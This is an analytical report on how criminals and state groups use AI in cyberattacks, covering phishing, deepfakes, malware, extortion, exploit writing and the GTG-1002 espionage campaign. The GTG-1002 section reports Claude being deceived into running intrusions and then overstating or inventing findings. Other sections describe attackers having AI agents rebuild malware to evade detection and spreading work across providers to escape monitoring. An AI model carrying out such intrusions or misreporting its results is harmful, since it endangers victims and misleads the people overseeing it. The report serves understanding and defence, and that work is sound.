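Phishing met the first and third conditions long before language models could write well. The laborious part of spear phishing, which targets one person, was researching the victim and writing a plausible message. Brundage and colleagues noted that by 2018 researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had built a program that wrote tweets tailored to a user's interests and got a high rate of clicks on the links.

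In 2024, Fred Heiding of Harvard and colleagues made a more careful measurement by sending phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. The first group got generic emails, and 12% clicked on the link. The second got emails that human experts had written for each recipient, and 54% clicked. For the third, AI looked up each person online and wrote the email by itself, and again 54% clicked. For the fourth, a person checked and adjusted the AI's work, and 56% clicked.

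With about 25 people in each group, any of the three higher figures could easily be off by 20 percentage points, so the experiment can't establish that AI is exactly as good as an expert. But the gap between 12% and the others is too big to be chance. If the figures are roughly right, AI's tailored emails were no more convincing than an expert's, but AI saved the expert's time. A criminal who had been sending generic emails, and could never have paid an expert to write thousands of tailored ones, would get more than four times as many clicks by switching to AI.

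OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that showed signs of working for Chinese intelligence and had used ChatGPT to help with phishing and scripting. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 automated most of a phishing operation. AI set up the websites, sent the emails and monitored for victims who had fallen for them, while the human operator intervened mainly to refine the AI's instructions. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, many of them in Ukraine.

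The change in language may matter even more to ordinary people, who can no longer rely on clumsy grammar to spot phishing. Brundage and colleagues suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably working from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to translate, write scripts and keep victims talking.

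AI has helped attackers less with the steps before and after the victim clicks. A phishing email still has to get past the filters, and a stolen password may be useless if the company also requires a physical security key. Attackers still need websites, accounts and some way to collect the money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who typically combined AI with such ordinary tools and sometimes used different models for different parts of an operation.

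Criminals may even be using the most capable models less for phishing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6% from the first half of that year to the second, while its use for finding accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%. One possible explanation is that free models now write good enough phishing emails, so criminals don't need to risk losing a Claude account.

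### Cloned voices and faces

Criminals were posing as company bosses by email well before AI could help them do it by phone. In 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier because a caller requesting the payment sounded like his German boss. The firm's insurer said the caller had used AI to imitate the boss's voice.

Convincing fakes on video calls took longer to appear. The best-known case occurred in January 2024 at Arup, a British engineering company. An employee in Hong Kong received an email about a secret transaction and suspected phishing, but was reassured by a video call with fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The company lost about $25 million in 15 transfers.

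In these cases AI saved labour and also gave criminals abilities they had lacked. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that most people cannot imitate a particular stranger's voice, and before deepfakes hardly anyone could have staged a meeting full of familiar faces. The fraud was old, but criminals could now attempt it against people who would have ignored an email.

Many attempts fail. *AI Hacking Incidents* also lists failed attempts in 2024 to impersonate the chief executives of LastPass, WPP, Ferrari and Wiz. Voice cloning does not give a caller the knowledge of the person being impersonated. At Ferrari, the executive who took the call asked which book the real chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

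It can be hard to tell whether a caller used AI. In February 2025 fraudsters posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, phoned some of the country's richest people and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced and froze. The tracker grades the use of AI in this case as only "suspected". Without a recording, a cloned voice can't be distinguished from a good human impression, so large totals for deepfake losses deserve some suspicion.

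Text impersonation is easier to count, at least for the company whose model writes the text. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. When users wanted proof, the studio used hired people for live video calls and social media follows, which made users less suspicious.

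Other scammers run several kinds of fraud. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams about three times as often as scammers used it to run them, according to The Washington Times (2025). That estimate only compares how often each use occurs, and one successful scam can cost a victim far more than several correct warnings save.

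### Malware written with AI

Writing malware was the most common use of AI in the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Of these, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, 65% used it to hide files or code from security software, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The researchers picked accounts that they knew enough about to classify, so the figures are a poor guide to how much of the world's malware involves AI, but they suggest which tasks attackers wanted to hand over to AI.

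AI has reduced the skill that this work requires, and coding agents seem to have made the biggest difference. For *Hacking with AI*, a study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, four people tried hacking exercises in June 2023 with either ChatGPT or a search engine. Three had never written code. ChatGPT helped them get working code faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice when it was wrong. The sample is too small to show much, but beginners did face this problem at the time. A coding agent can test its own code, so the user has less to check.

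By 2025–26, 80% of the accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers gave each account a risk score that included the user's technical skill. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score and explained about 8% of its variation. Claude graded skill from users' prompts and tool use, so the measure is rough, but the low correlation fits the view that beginners are getting a lot of help.

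The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers were asking for more help inside live networks, but the researchers said better detection may explain part of the rise.

Established groups have mostly added AI to their existing tools and methods. In October 2025 OpenAI described Russian-language groups trying to refine parts of their malware, such as programs that steal passwords, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). OpenAI said it had found "no evidence of new tactics" and that its models had not given attackers novel offensive abilities, as The Washington Times reported. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a year later Anthropic reached a similar one about much more ambitious operations, none of which depended on an entirely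 new technique.

AI can make a familiar technique harder to stop. Security products recognise a lot of malware by features they have seen before, so attackers used to have to rework their malware themselves once it was detected. GTG-20006, the Russian group with the automated phishing operation, gave this job to AI agents. When the agents found that a security product had detected the group's malware, they altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Brundage and colleagues had described this kind of feedback loop in 2018.

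Anthropic argues that the loop shifts the burden back onto defenders, because attackers can in theory replace their malware faster than defenders can write new detections. The argument is strongest for products that check only a file's contents. However often the agents rebuild a password stealer, it still has to read passwords and send them somewhere, and defenders can watch for that behaviour.

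Another type of malware queries a language model while it runs. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described one such program, LameHug, which attackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. LameHug used an openly available language model, hosted online, to generate the commands it carried out. CERT-UA linked the program with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

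The commands did routine work, such as collecting information about the computer and copying documents. A programmer could have written them into the malware in advance, so the model added little to what the malware could do. But using the model kept the commands out of the file that security software inspects. It also made the malware depend on whoever hosted the model.

Claims about this sort of malware need checking. PromptLock, which the security company ESET announced in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University that nobody had used in an attack.

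### Extortion and stolen payments

Thieves who copy a company's files often get far more than they can read. The documents that would embarrass the company or its customers may be a tiny part of the total, and in a language that none of the thieves knows. Finding those documents by hand is slow, but language models do it well, and extortionists already knew how to make money from them.

In 2025 Anthropic stopped a criminal who had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, some of them in healthcare, the emergency services and government. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* reported that the criminal threatened to publish stolen personal data and asked some victims for six-figure sums. Claude decided which data to take, analysed the victims' financial records to set the ransoms and helped to write the demands, according to Security Boulevard's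 *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). This is close to the 2018 scenario in which software estimates what victims will pay, but the estimate was easier to make because the criminal had already broken in and had the victims' own figures.

The operations that Anthropic described in 2026 were larger. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted stolen material on a public website to pressure the company to pay. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Some of these attackers did not understand the systems they had broken into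 and relied on the AI to find the valuable data.

AI made stealing and sorting data faster. Anthropic found no similar change in how much an attack could earn, and people still made most decisions about targets and money. Even when a theft succeeds, the reported figure is often the amount the attackers hoped to get, which may differ from what they received. One group took about 26 gigabytes from a victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data, either as a ransom or from buyers on criminal forums.

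It is hard to establish whether AI has increased extortion overall. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to raise the global ransomware threat over the following two years, but "threat" can't be counted. Counts of ransomware attacks could also miss an increase in extortion, because in the best-documented AI cases the criminals threatened to publish data, which they could do without locking any files.

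Attackers who redirect a payment don't have to negotiate a ransom. In November 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) warned that AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorised payments. The victims included banks, other financial firms, and technology companies that support government-linked payments or handle payouts to suppliers. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers altered business records or approval arrangements, then let the normal payment process run. The transfers went through trusted systems and raised no alert. CERT-In did not say how much the victims lost or who was responsible.

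Dishonest employees have long committed this kind of fraud. An outsider must also learn how a company approves its payments, and AI agents can help by working through unfamiliar systems quickly. In a financially motivated campaign against Indian organisations, CERT-In found that agents had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours.

AI's role in the payment cases themselves is less clear. None of the methods CERT-In listed for them requires AI. Its description of agents that scan for exposed systems, adapt exploits for known flaws and change approach after an error came from separate investigations across several sectors. Mirsky and colleagues had listed tampering with records among the tasks where AI would help attackers. The attackers in the payment cases did tamper with records, but unless investigators show that AI chose or made the changes, the forecast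 was at best partly right.

The attackers still needed accounts to receive the money, and they relied on companies not checking changes to their own records. A company can stop some of these payments, whether a person or an AI agent made the change, by phoning the supplier on a number it already has before paying into a new account.

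## Finding and exploiting software flaws faster

Attackers can break into a company through flaws in its software, and a phone call to a supplier offers no protection against this. Finding such a flaw and writing an exploit for it used to take rare skill and a lot of time. AI has made both tasks faster. This was one of the easier changes to predict, because attackers already exploited software flaws, zero-days sold for high prices, and by 2025 DARPA's competition had shown that AI could find flaws without human help.

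### Why the work suits AI

Much of the work of finding software flaws is reading code. A large program can have millions of lines, nearly all of them harmless, and a flaw may depend on two passages that different people wrote years apart. Specialists who can spot such flaws are rare, and they get tired. Anyone with enough money can run many copies of an AI model over the same code for as long as they like.

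Models also make many wrong guesses, and the search would be too expensive if a person had to check each one. For some flaws, a machine can do the checking. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, gives the example of errors in how a program handles memory. A test shows whether the program crashes, so an AI agent can be wrong thousands of times and still find a real flaw. Czarniak thinks this explains why AI has found so many flaws in web browsers and operating systems.

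Other flaws cause no visible malfunction. If a payroll program lets a junior clerk see everyone's salary, only someone who knows the company's rules can tell that anything is wrong. When an agent fails to exploit a suspected flaw of this kind, it can't easily tell whether the flaw doesn't exist or it just made a poor attempt. People then have to sort the real findings from the false ones, and Czarniak warns that models produce findings much faster than engineers can review them.

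A published fix makes the search for a flaw much shorter because it shows which part of the program the maker changed. The flaw in the old version is somewhere near there, so attackers can study the change to find a way into machines that haven't been updated. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google's analysts think this may make n-days a more efficient use of AI than zero-days. The exploit_agent system worked from published fixes.

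### Claude Mythos and the first criminal case

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers. It had decided not to release the model generally, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Mythos was a general-purpose model, and deSouza (2026) of Google wrote that same month, in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, that such models could excel at finding vulnerabilities even if they weren't built for it.

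Anthropic used "zero-day" for a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. Google's annual count uses a stricter definition. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) includes a flaw only if attackers exploited it before a fix was publicly available, so a flaw that Mythos finds and the maker fixes before attackers exploit it is not counted. Much of the confusion about AI and zero-days comes from mixing up these two meanings.

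Attackers exploit far fewer flaws than AI finds. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) gives figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use. In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of its disclosures and said Claude had made 23,019 findings. The ledger had 1,611 entries. By late July, 126 of those had become CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), and attackers had exploited one.

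| | Number | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | |
| Entries in the ledger | 1,611 | 7% |
| Published CVEs | 126 | 8% |
| Known to have been exploited | 1 | 0.8% |

Only the last row is about attackers, and one exploited flaw out of 126 is close to the number expected at the general rate of about 1.4%. The earlier rows mostly concern checking and paperwork. The remaining findings may include duplicates, false alarms and serious flaws that still have no fix, but the totals don't show how many of each there are. VulnCheck also found that more than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy, and that the company had not added to the ledger since it opened.

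The first criminal case came in May. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes several well-known cybercriminals who were planning to attack many organisations at once through a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Their exploit got around the tool's two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google had "high confidence" that they used an AI model to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini.

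That confidence came from the look of the exploit's code, which had tidy, textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that AI wrote the code but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argued that the tool's developers had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and that language models are better than conventional scanners at noticing that sort of contradiction.

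The planned attack caused no known damage. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, and the criminals' errors in implementing it probably interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix, and said that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. If nobody used the exploit on a victim before then, the flaw would not qualify as a zero-day under Google's own definition. The case shows that criminals were using AI for this work by the spring of 2026.

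### PaperCut and PHP

In late August, attackers exploited two flaws together in PaperCut's print management software before the company had disclosed them. Within a day of the disclosure, security researchers, including some at the firm Huntress, used language models to build working exploits to show what was possible. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and the attackers are believed to have used language models to write their exploits. Riley attributes the account of the campaign to the security company GreyNoise, which found that in one case the intruders gained administrator control of the network within minutes.

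The PHP case in October looked much more dangerous at first but has so far done much less harm. PHP is a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, which stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Ferreira (2026) also reported, in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the problem. In 2026 a security team called Calif, with help from AI, turned old bugs into working exploits. The PHP Foundation then spent months getting fixes for the two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, to the largest web hosts before publishing the fixes on 21 October.

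OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the PHP2Shell flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). AI probably did produce the first working exploits, but that lead was gone by the time the fix came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon saw attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix. Whittaker suggests that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

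Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the fix, but Otto reported that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, reported that dozens of experts said on 23 October that they knew of no successful attack. Most of the public exploits worked only in laboratory conditions because real servers had a standard protection that defeated them. The security company Sophos announced a successful attack and then retracted the announcement. VulnCheck's researchers built an exploit that overcame the protection, but they found it far from easy.

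An AI agent can automatically check that its exploit works on a test machine, but that is weak evidence that it will work on a server with different settings. Someone who can't tell whether the exploit works elsewhere will publish it anyway. The flood of useless code also wasted defenders' time, since "exploitation attempts" in a company's statistics could mean a serious intruder or a botnet running code that had no chance of working.

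On 25 October, the Israeli security company Dream observed an attack that had taken full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, out of 240 devices on the target list. Three of the servers belonged to an environment linked to the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the attacker, whom Dream suspected of links to China, had built a private exploit for one vendor's firewalls. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code installed on the attacker's machines and thought the style of the code pointed to AI, which makes this an AI-assisted attack. The evidence doesn't establish how much of the exploit was AI's work.

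| | PaperCut | PHP |
|---|---|---|
| First known attempts by attackers | Late August, before disclosure | 17 October, four days before the fix |
| Working exploits by defenders | Within a day of disclosure | Months before the fix |
| Public exploits after disclosure | No published count | Hundreds within days, most of them useless |
| Best-documented attack after disclosure | Four days later, hundreds of organisations | Observed four days later, 25 servers |

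By December people were asking whether the security industry had overreacted. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether it was "mass hysteria". The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle the question, because the big web hosts had the fix before the public announcement, and Whittaker thinks this was much of the reason. He also thinks it was lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. An easily exploited flaw in equally common software, without months of secret preparation, would be a better test of how bad attacks can get.

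### More zero-days, but no higher rate of exploitation

Google's counts of exploited zero-days rose sharply over the same period. Charrier and colleagues recorded 90 for 2025, or about eight a month, compared with 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023. According to Otto, the monthly figure was 11 earlier in 2026 and 22 in August.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain August's 22 zero-days. If zero-days arrived independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. But they don't arrive independently, because attackers often need two or three flaws for one attack and each is counted separately. PaperCut alone could account for two of the 22. Google also counts only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed, and defenders using AI may be detecting more of them. The doubling deserves attention, but one month is not enough to show a trend.

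In September, Google said attackers had exploited 141 vulnerabilities from January to August, more than the 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. It attributed the increase to attackers' quick use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". That is hard to reconcile with its other figures, which give 11 zero-days a month from January to July and 22 in August. These add up to 99, or 70% of the 141, compared with 90 of the 127, or 71%, in 2025. If both sets of figures come from the same records, zero-days and n-days grew at about the same pace.

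In VulnCheck's results for the first half of 2026, by contrast, flaws found with AI's help do not seem especially dangerous. Its researcher Patrick Garrity identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had credited AI with helping to find. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) quotes Garrity's conclusion that AI-discovered flaws are not "inherently more likely to be exploited".

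This evidence conflicts less than it seems to, because Garrity compared flaws by who found them, not by how attackers exploit them. If a person discovers a flaw and a criminal then uses AI to write the exploit, his comparison counts the flaw as found by a human. Criminals who find flaws with AI also don't report them for credit, so most of the 1,061 flaws must have come from researchers and software makers who wanted them fixed.

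Software makers have been fixing many more flaws. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two versions of its Chrome browser in June 2026, more than the 1,036 it had fixed in the previous two years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws. The Next Web reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 in its July update, compared with 309 a year before. When a maker finds its own flaw and users install the fix before anyone else notices, the number of known vulnerabilities rises even though fewer attacks are possible.

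Published vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous six months, while those known to be exploited rose by only 10% in VulnCheck's data. The share that attackers exploited therefore fell, even though the number rose. The number matters more to victims, because a hospital with an unpatched server is no safer when more flaws that nobody exploits are published.

VulnCheck's study also ended too early to catch the consequences of many AI discoveries. Its period closed on 30 June, before the PaperCut and PHP cases and Google's count of 22. Anthropic had launched Project Glasswing only in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI had announced their own systems for finding flaws in May. Flaws in VulnCheck's data took a median of 80 days to go from publication to exploited status. At that pace, half of the flaws published on 11 April that attackers would eventually exploit would not yet have been listed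 as exploited at the end of June.

Defenders' discoveries can help attackers. In a case from February, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. According to Google's September figures, one group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. The attackers targeted organisations that had not installed the fix.

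### Time to exploit

Security companies measure this race by time to exploit, which for a single flaw is the number of days from the release of the fix to the first known exploitation. It is negative when attackers exploit the flaw before the fix is released, as with every zero-day. The figure depends heavily on what counts as exploitation. For the PHP flaws, it was −4 days counting the attempts that Amazon saw, but +4 days counting only the break-ins that Dream saw.

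Mandiant put the average at −7 days in its 2026 report. Czarniak takes this to mean that attackers often exploit vulnerabilities a week before a fix exists, but an average can't show that by itself. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its fix, another 4 days after and a third 5 days after. The average is

(−30 + 4 + 5) / 3 = −7

even though attackers exploited two of the three only after the fix was out. A few zero-days that stayed secret for months can drag the whole figure below zero. The average also leaves out the great majority of vulnerabilities, which nobody is known to have exploited.

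VulnCheck measures the time from when a flaw enters the public catalogue to when VulnCheck lists it as exploited. The median is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. A few extreme cases don't distort a median, although CyberScoop calls the same figure an average. VulnCheck's measure and the other company's both indicate that attackers are moving quickly, but they cover different things, so the gap between the two figures isn't meaningful.

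How long a computer is exposed to a known exploit depends on the time to exploit, *t*, and the number of days the owner takes to install the fix, *d*, both counted from the day the fix is released. The exposure lasts *d* − *t* days, or zero if the owner installs the fix before the exploit appears.

| Time to exploit | Days exposed if the owner takes 2 days | Days exposed if the owner takes 30 days |
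|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0 | 10 |
| 1 day | 1 | 29 |
| −7 days | 9 | 37 |

When exploits took weeks to write, system owners were exposed only if they were slow to install a patch, and then only for part of the delay. AI can now produce some exploits in a day, so an owner who waits a month to patch is exposed for nearly the whole month. Better AI can't lengthen this exposure much, since cutting the time to exploit from one day to one hour adds less than a day.

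A flaw is usually more dangerous in the days after its fix is published than in the days before. A group with a zero-day has reason to use it sparingly, because each attack risks someone discovering it. Once the fix is out, the group no longer has that reason, and many more attackers join in, as happened with BeyondTrust. Owners can do little about a secret flaw except limit the damage, but once there is an update they can install it.

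The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency now recommends installing a fix within three days when there is evidence of exploitation and either the system is exposed to the internet or a break-in would have serious effects. The deadline is tight, but the big PaperCut campaign came four days after disclosure, and Dream saw the PHP attack four days after the fix. An organisation that met the deadline would have avoided the PaperCut campaign, unless it was already among the zero-day victims.

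Few organisations are that fast. On 22 October, the day after the PHP fix, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on fixed ones, according to Greig. The count may overstate the problem, because some suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number. But many servers were running PHP releases that were out of date before the announcement. In Dream's case PHP was inside a commercial firewall, so owners might not have known it was there and would have needed an update from the firewall's maker.

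Companies also have good reason to delay updates. An update can break the software that a hospital or factory runs on, so administrators test it first, and in July they had 622 Microsoft fixes to handle. Software makers have a growing workload too. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is getting more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. AI can write some of the fixes and help with the testing, but a fix only helps if administrators trust it enough to install it.

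### What a lasting advantage would look like

deSouza expects software makers to build AI into their development work eventually, which would make code harder to exploit than ever. In the meantime he sees a "critical window of risk", when attackers have similar tools and the old flaws are still there. The prediction is reasonable, but a window can stay open for a long time, and people can check whether it is closing.

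Chrome's 1,072 fixes in June may mean that AI was clearing out flaws that had built up over many years, and later fixes will offer a fairly clean test of this. If it is true, Google should find fewer and fewer flaws as it keeps searching with models at least as good, and most of those should be in new code. If Google is still fixing a thousand a month in 2028, either the supply of old flaws is enormous or programmers, with AI's help, are adding new ones as fast as Google removes them. Defenders could then be working harder every year without making software any safer.

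The strongest sign that AI favors attackers would be a steady supply of zero-days in software its makers had already searched with the best available models. That would mean attackers were finding flaws that defenders' searches had missed. Several quarters at August's level would also be much stronger evidence than August alone, particularly if the number of victims rose with the number of flaws. VulnCheck counts the flaws that reach exploited status within 31 days of publication. Its latest figures show about 200, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. If AI is giving attackers a lasting lead on n-days, that number should start to rise.

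Defenders could also win without finding every flaw. If most machines installed fixes within a day or two, attackers who wait for a fix and work backwards from it would have few targets left, however good their models were. They would have to go back to looking for zero-days, which are harder to find and lose much of their value once someone notices them. But a great many machines would have to change. Many of those running PHP, for example, are devices kept in cupboards, whose owners have never heard of PHP and whose makers may have stopped sending updates.

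## Intrusions that AI mostly carries out while people decide

After exploiting a flaw to get into a system, an attacker may still have much of the intrusion left to carry out. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying operation in which AI did most of that later work too, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. It remains the best-known semi-autonomous attack, and people still disagree about how much of it the AI ran.

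### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, but it did not publish the evidence for this.

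The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and named none of the victims. If a handful means about five, the attackers got into about one target in six.

An operator began by giving Claude a target. The attackers had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and it then surveyed the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits. Where it got in, it searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. It could work on several targets at once and resume a job in a later session.

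A human operator had to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, which seems to mean per target.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They can also expose spies, because a failed login can alert the target.

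The group relied on ordinary, freely available security-testing tools and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude. Anthropic considered the spying campaign an escalation from the extortion case it had disclosed that summer because people were much less involved, even though the campaign was larger.

### What the 80–90% measures

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that some security specialists were sceptical. It is also unclear what the figure is a percentage of. In the full report, Anthropic applied it to "tactical operations" but put people's share at 10–20% of "total effort". In the web summary, it applied the 80–90% to the whole campaign. Building the attackers' software, for example, would count as effort but probably not as a tactical operation.

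The figure doesn't seem to come from counting actions. Claude made thousands of requests at the campaign's peak alone. Six human decisions for each of 30 targets would total 180, and most targets probably never reached the sixth. By that count, AI's share of the actions would be above 90%, perhaps far above.

Working time doesn't fit very well either. Anthropic published rough timings for two parts of the operation, from which the operator's share follows.

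| Task | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
| Taking data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |

AI's share of the time was therefore 86–99%, which overlaps with Anthropic's range only if the operator was slow and the run was fast. These timings also exclude any time Claude spent waiting for approval.

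The rest of the human effort may have gone into checking Claude's claims. Someone could spend an hour finding out that a list of passwords is useless, which is work but not a critical decision. This is a guess, since Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at its percentages beyond saying that it had analysed the operation's pace, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity.

Anthropic's web summary originally said Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is a much lower rate. At three requests a second, spread evenly over 30 targets, each target would receive one request every ten seconds.

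Even at the corrected rate, software must have been issuing the requests, because no small team could type that fast for long. The speed doesn't show that the software was making choices, since ordinary scanners are fast too. The better evidence for autonomy is that, between approvals, Claude wrote exploits for flaws it had just found, which nobody could have written for it in advance.

### Orchestrated or hybrid

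Anthropic called the operation "AI-orchestrated" and believed it was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run "without substantial human intervention". Paganini (2025), in *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons*, called it hybrid. He argued that people had designed the attack, set its objectives and made every strategic decision, including whom to target and how far to escalate. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that runs simulated attacks with AI laboratories, treats the model as the main operator, running most of the intrusion within objectives and rough limits that people set.

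Paganini got some of the facts wrong. He described an AI system trained specially for attacks and run in simulations, but the group used a commercial coding agent against real organisations. He also thought full automation was far beyond the AI of the time, but Google reported its "fully automated" attack less than a year later. But Anthropic's own account supports his point about targets and escalation.

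The two sides therefore mostly agree on who did what but disagree about which decisions matter. The word "orchestrated" doesn't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic used it in two ways. In one passage, Claude was the orchestration system and divided the work among several agents. In the next, it was an "execution engine" inside a larger program that moved the attack from one phase to another. If the attackers had fixed the order of the phases when they wrote the program, some of the planning between approvals was also human.

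It is also unclear how Claude would have handled a defender who resisted. Paganini said that Claude never decided how to respond to unexpected defences. Anthropic described a system that adapted its requests to what it had discovered, but gave no example of a victim noticing the intrusion and trying to stop it.

This attack was semi-autonomous, since it stopped several times per target until someone approved the next move. The description "AI-orchestrated" is compatible with that, but "without substantial human intervention" is harder to defend, because the attack could not have continued without the approvals, however little time they took.

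The approvals may have involved very little judgement, though. In Anthropic's example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing hours of work and Claude's recommendation about what to do next. If the operators nearly always agreed, Claude was in practice choosing the next move, but Paganini's description is more accurate if they often refused. The refusal rate would be better evidence of who was in charge than the 80–90% figure, but Anthropic has not published it.

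### How much outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic published no conversations with Claude and no technical traces that another company could search for in its own records. MITRE's entry for the campaign in its catalogue of attackers' methods adds little independent confirmation, because it cites one source for every technique it lists and its details closely match Anthropic's report. MITRE is a little more cautious than Anthropic about who the attackers were, calling them a "likely China nexus" group.

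The victims could confirm that someone had broken in and perhaps how fast the intruder worked, but not whether an operator had approved each move. Anthropic could see the approvals, but only in the work done with Claude. If the attackers also used another company's model or did some of the work by hand elsewhere, Anthropic's estimate of AI's share of the work could be too high or too low.

Irregular warned that attackers could spread a campaign over several AI companies so that none saw more than a fragment. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google found a Chinese-linked espionage group using software that let it switch between Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Google also suspects another group of running open-weight models inside victims' cloud systems, where no AI company could monitor the prompts.

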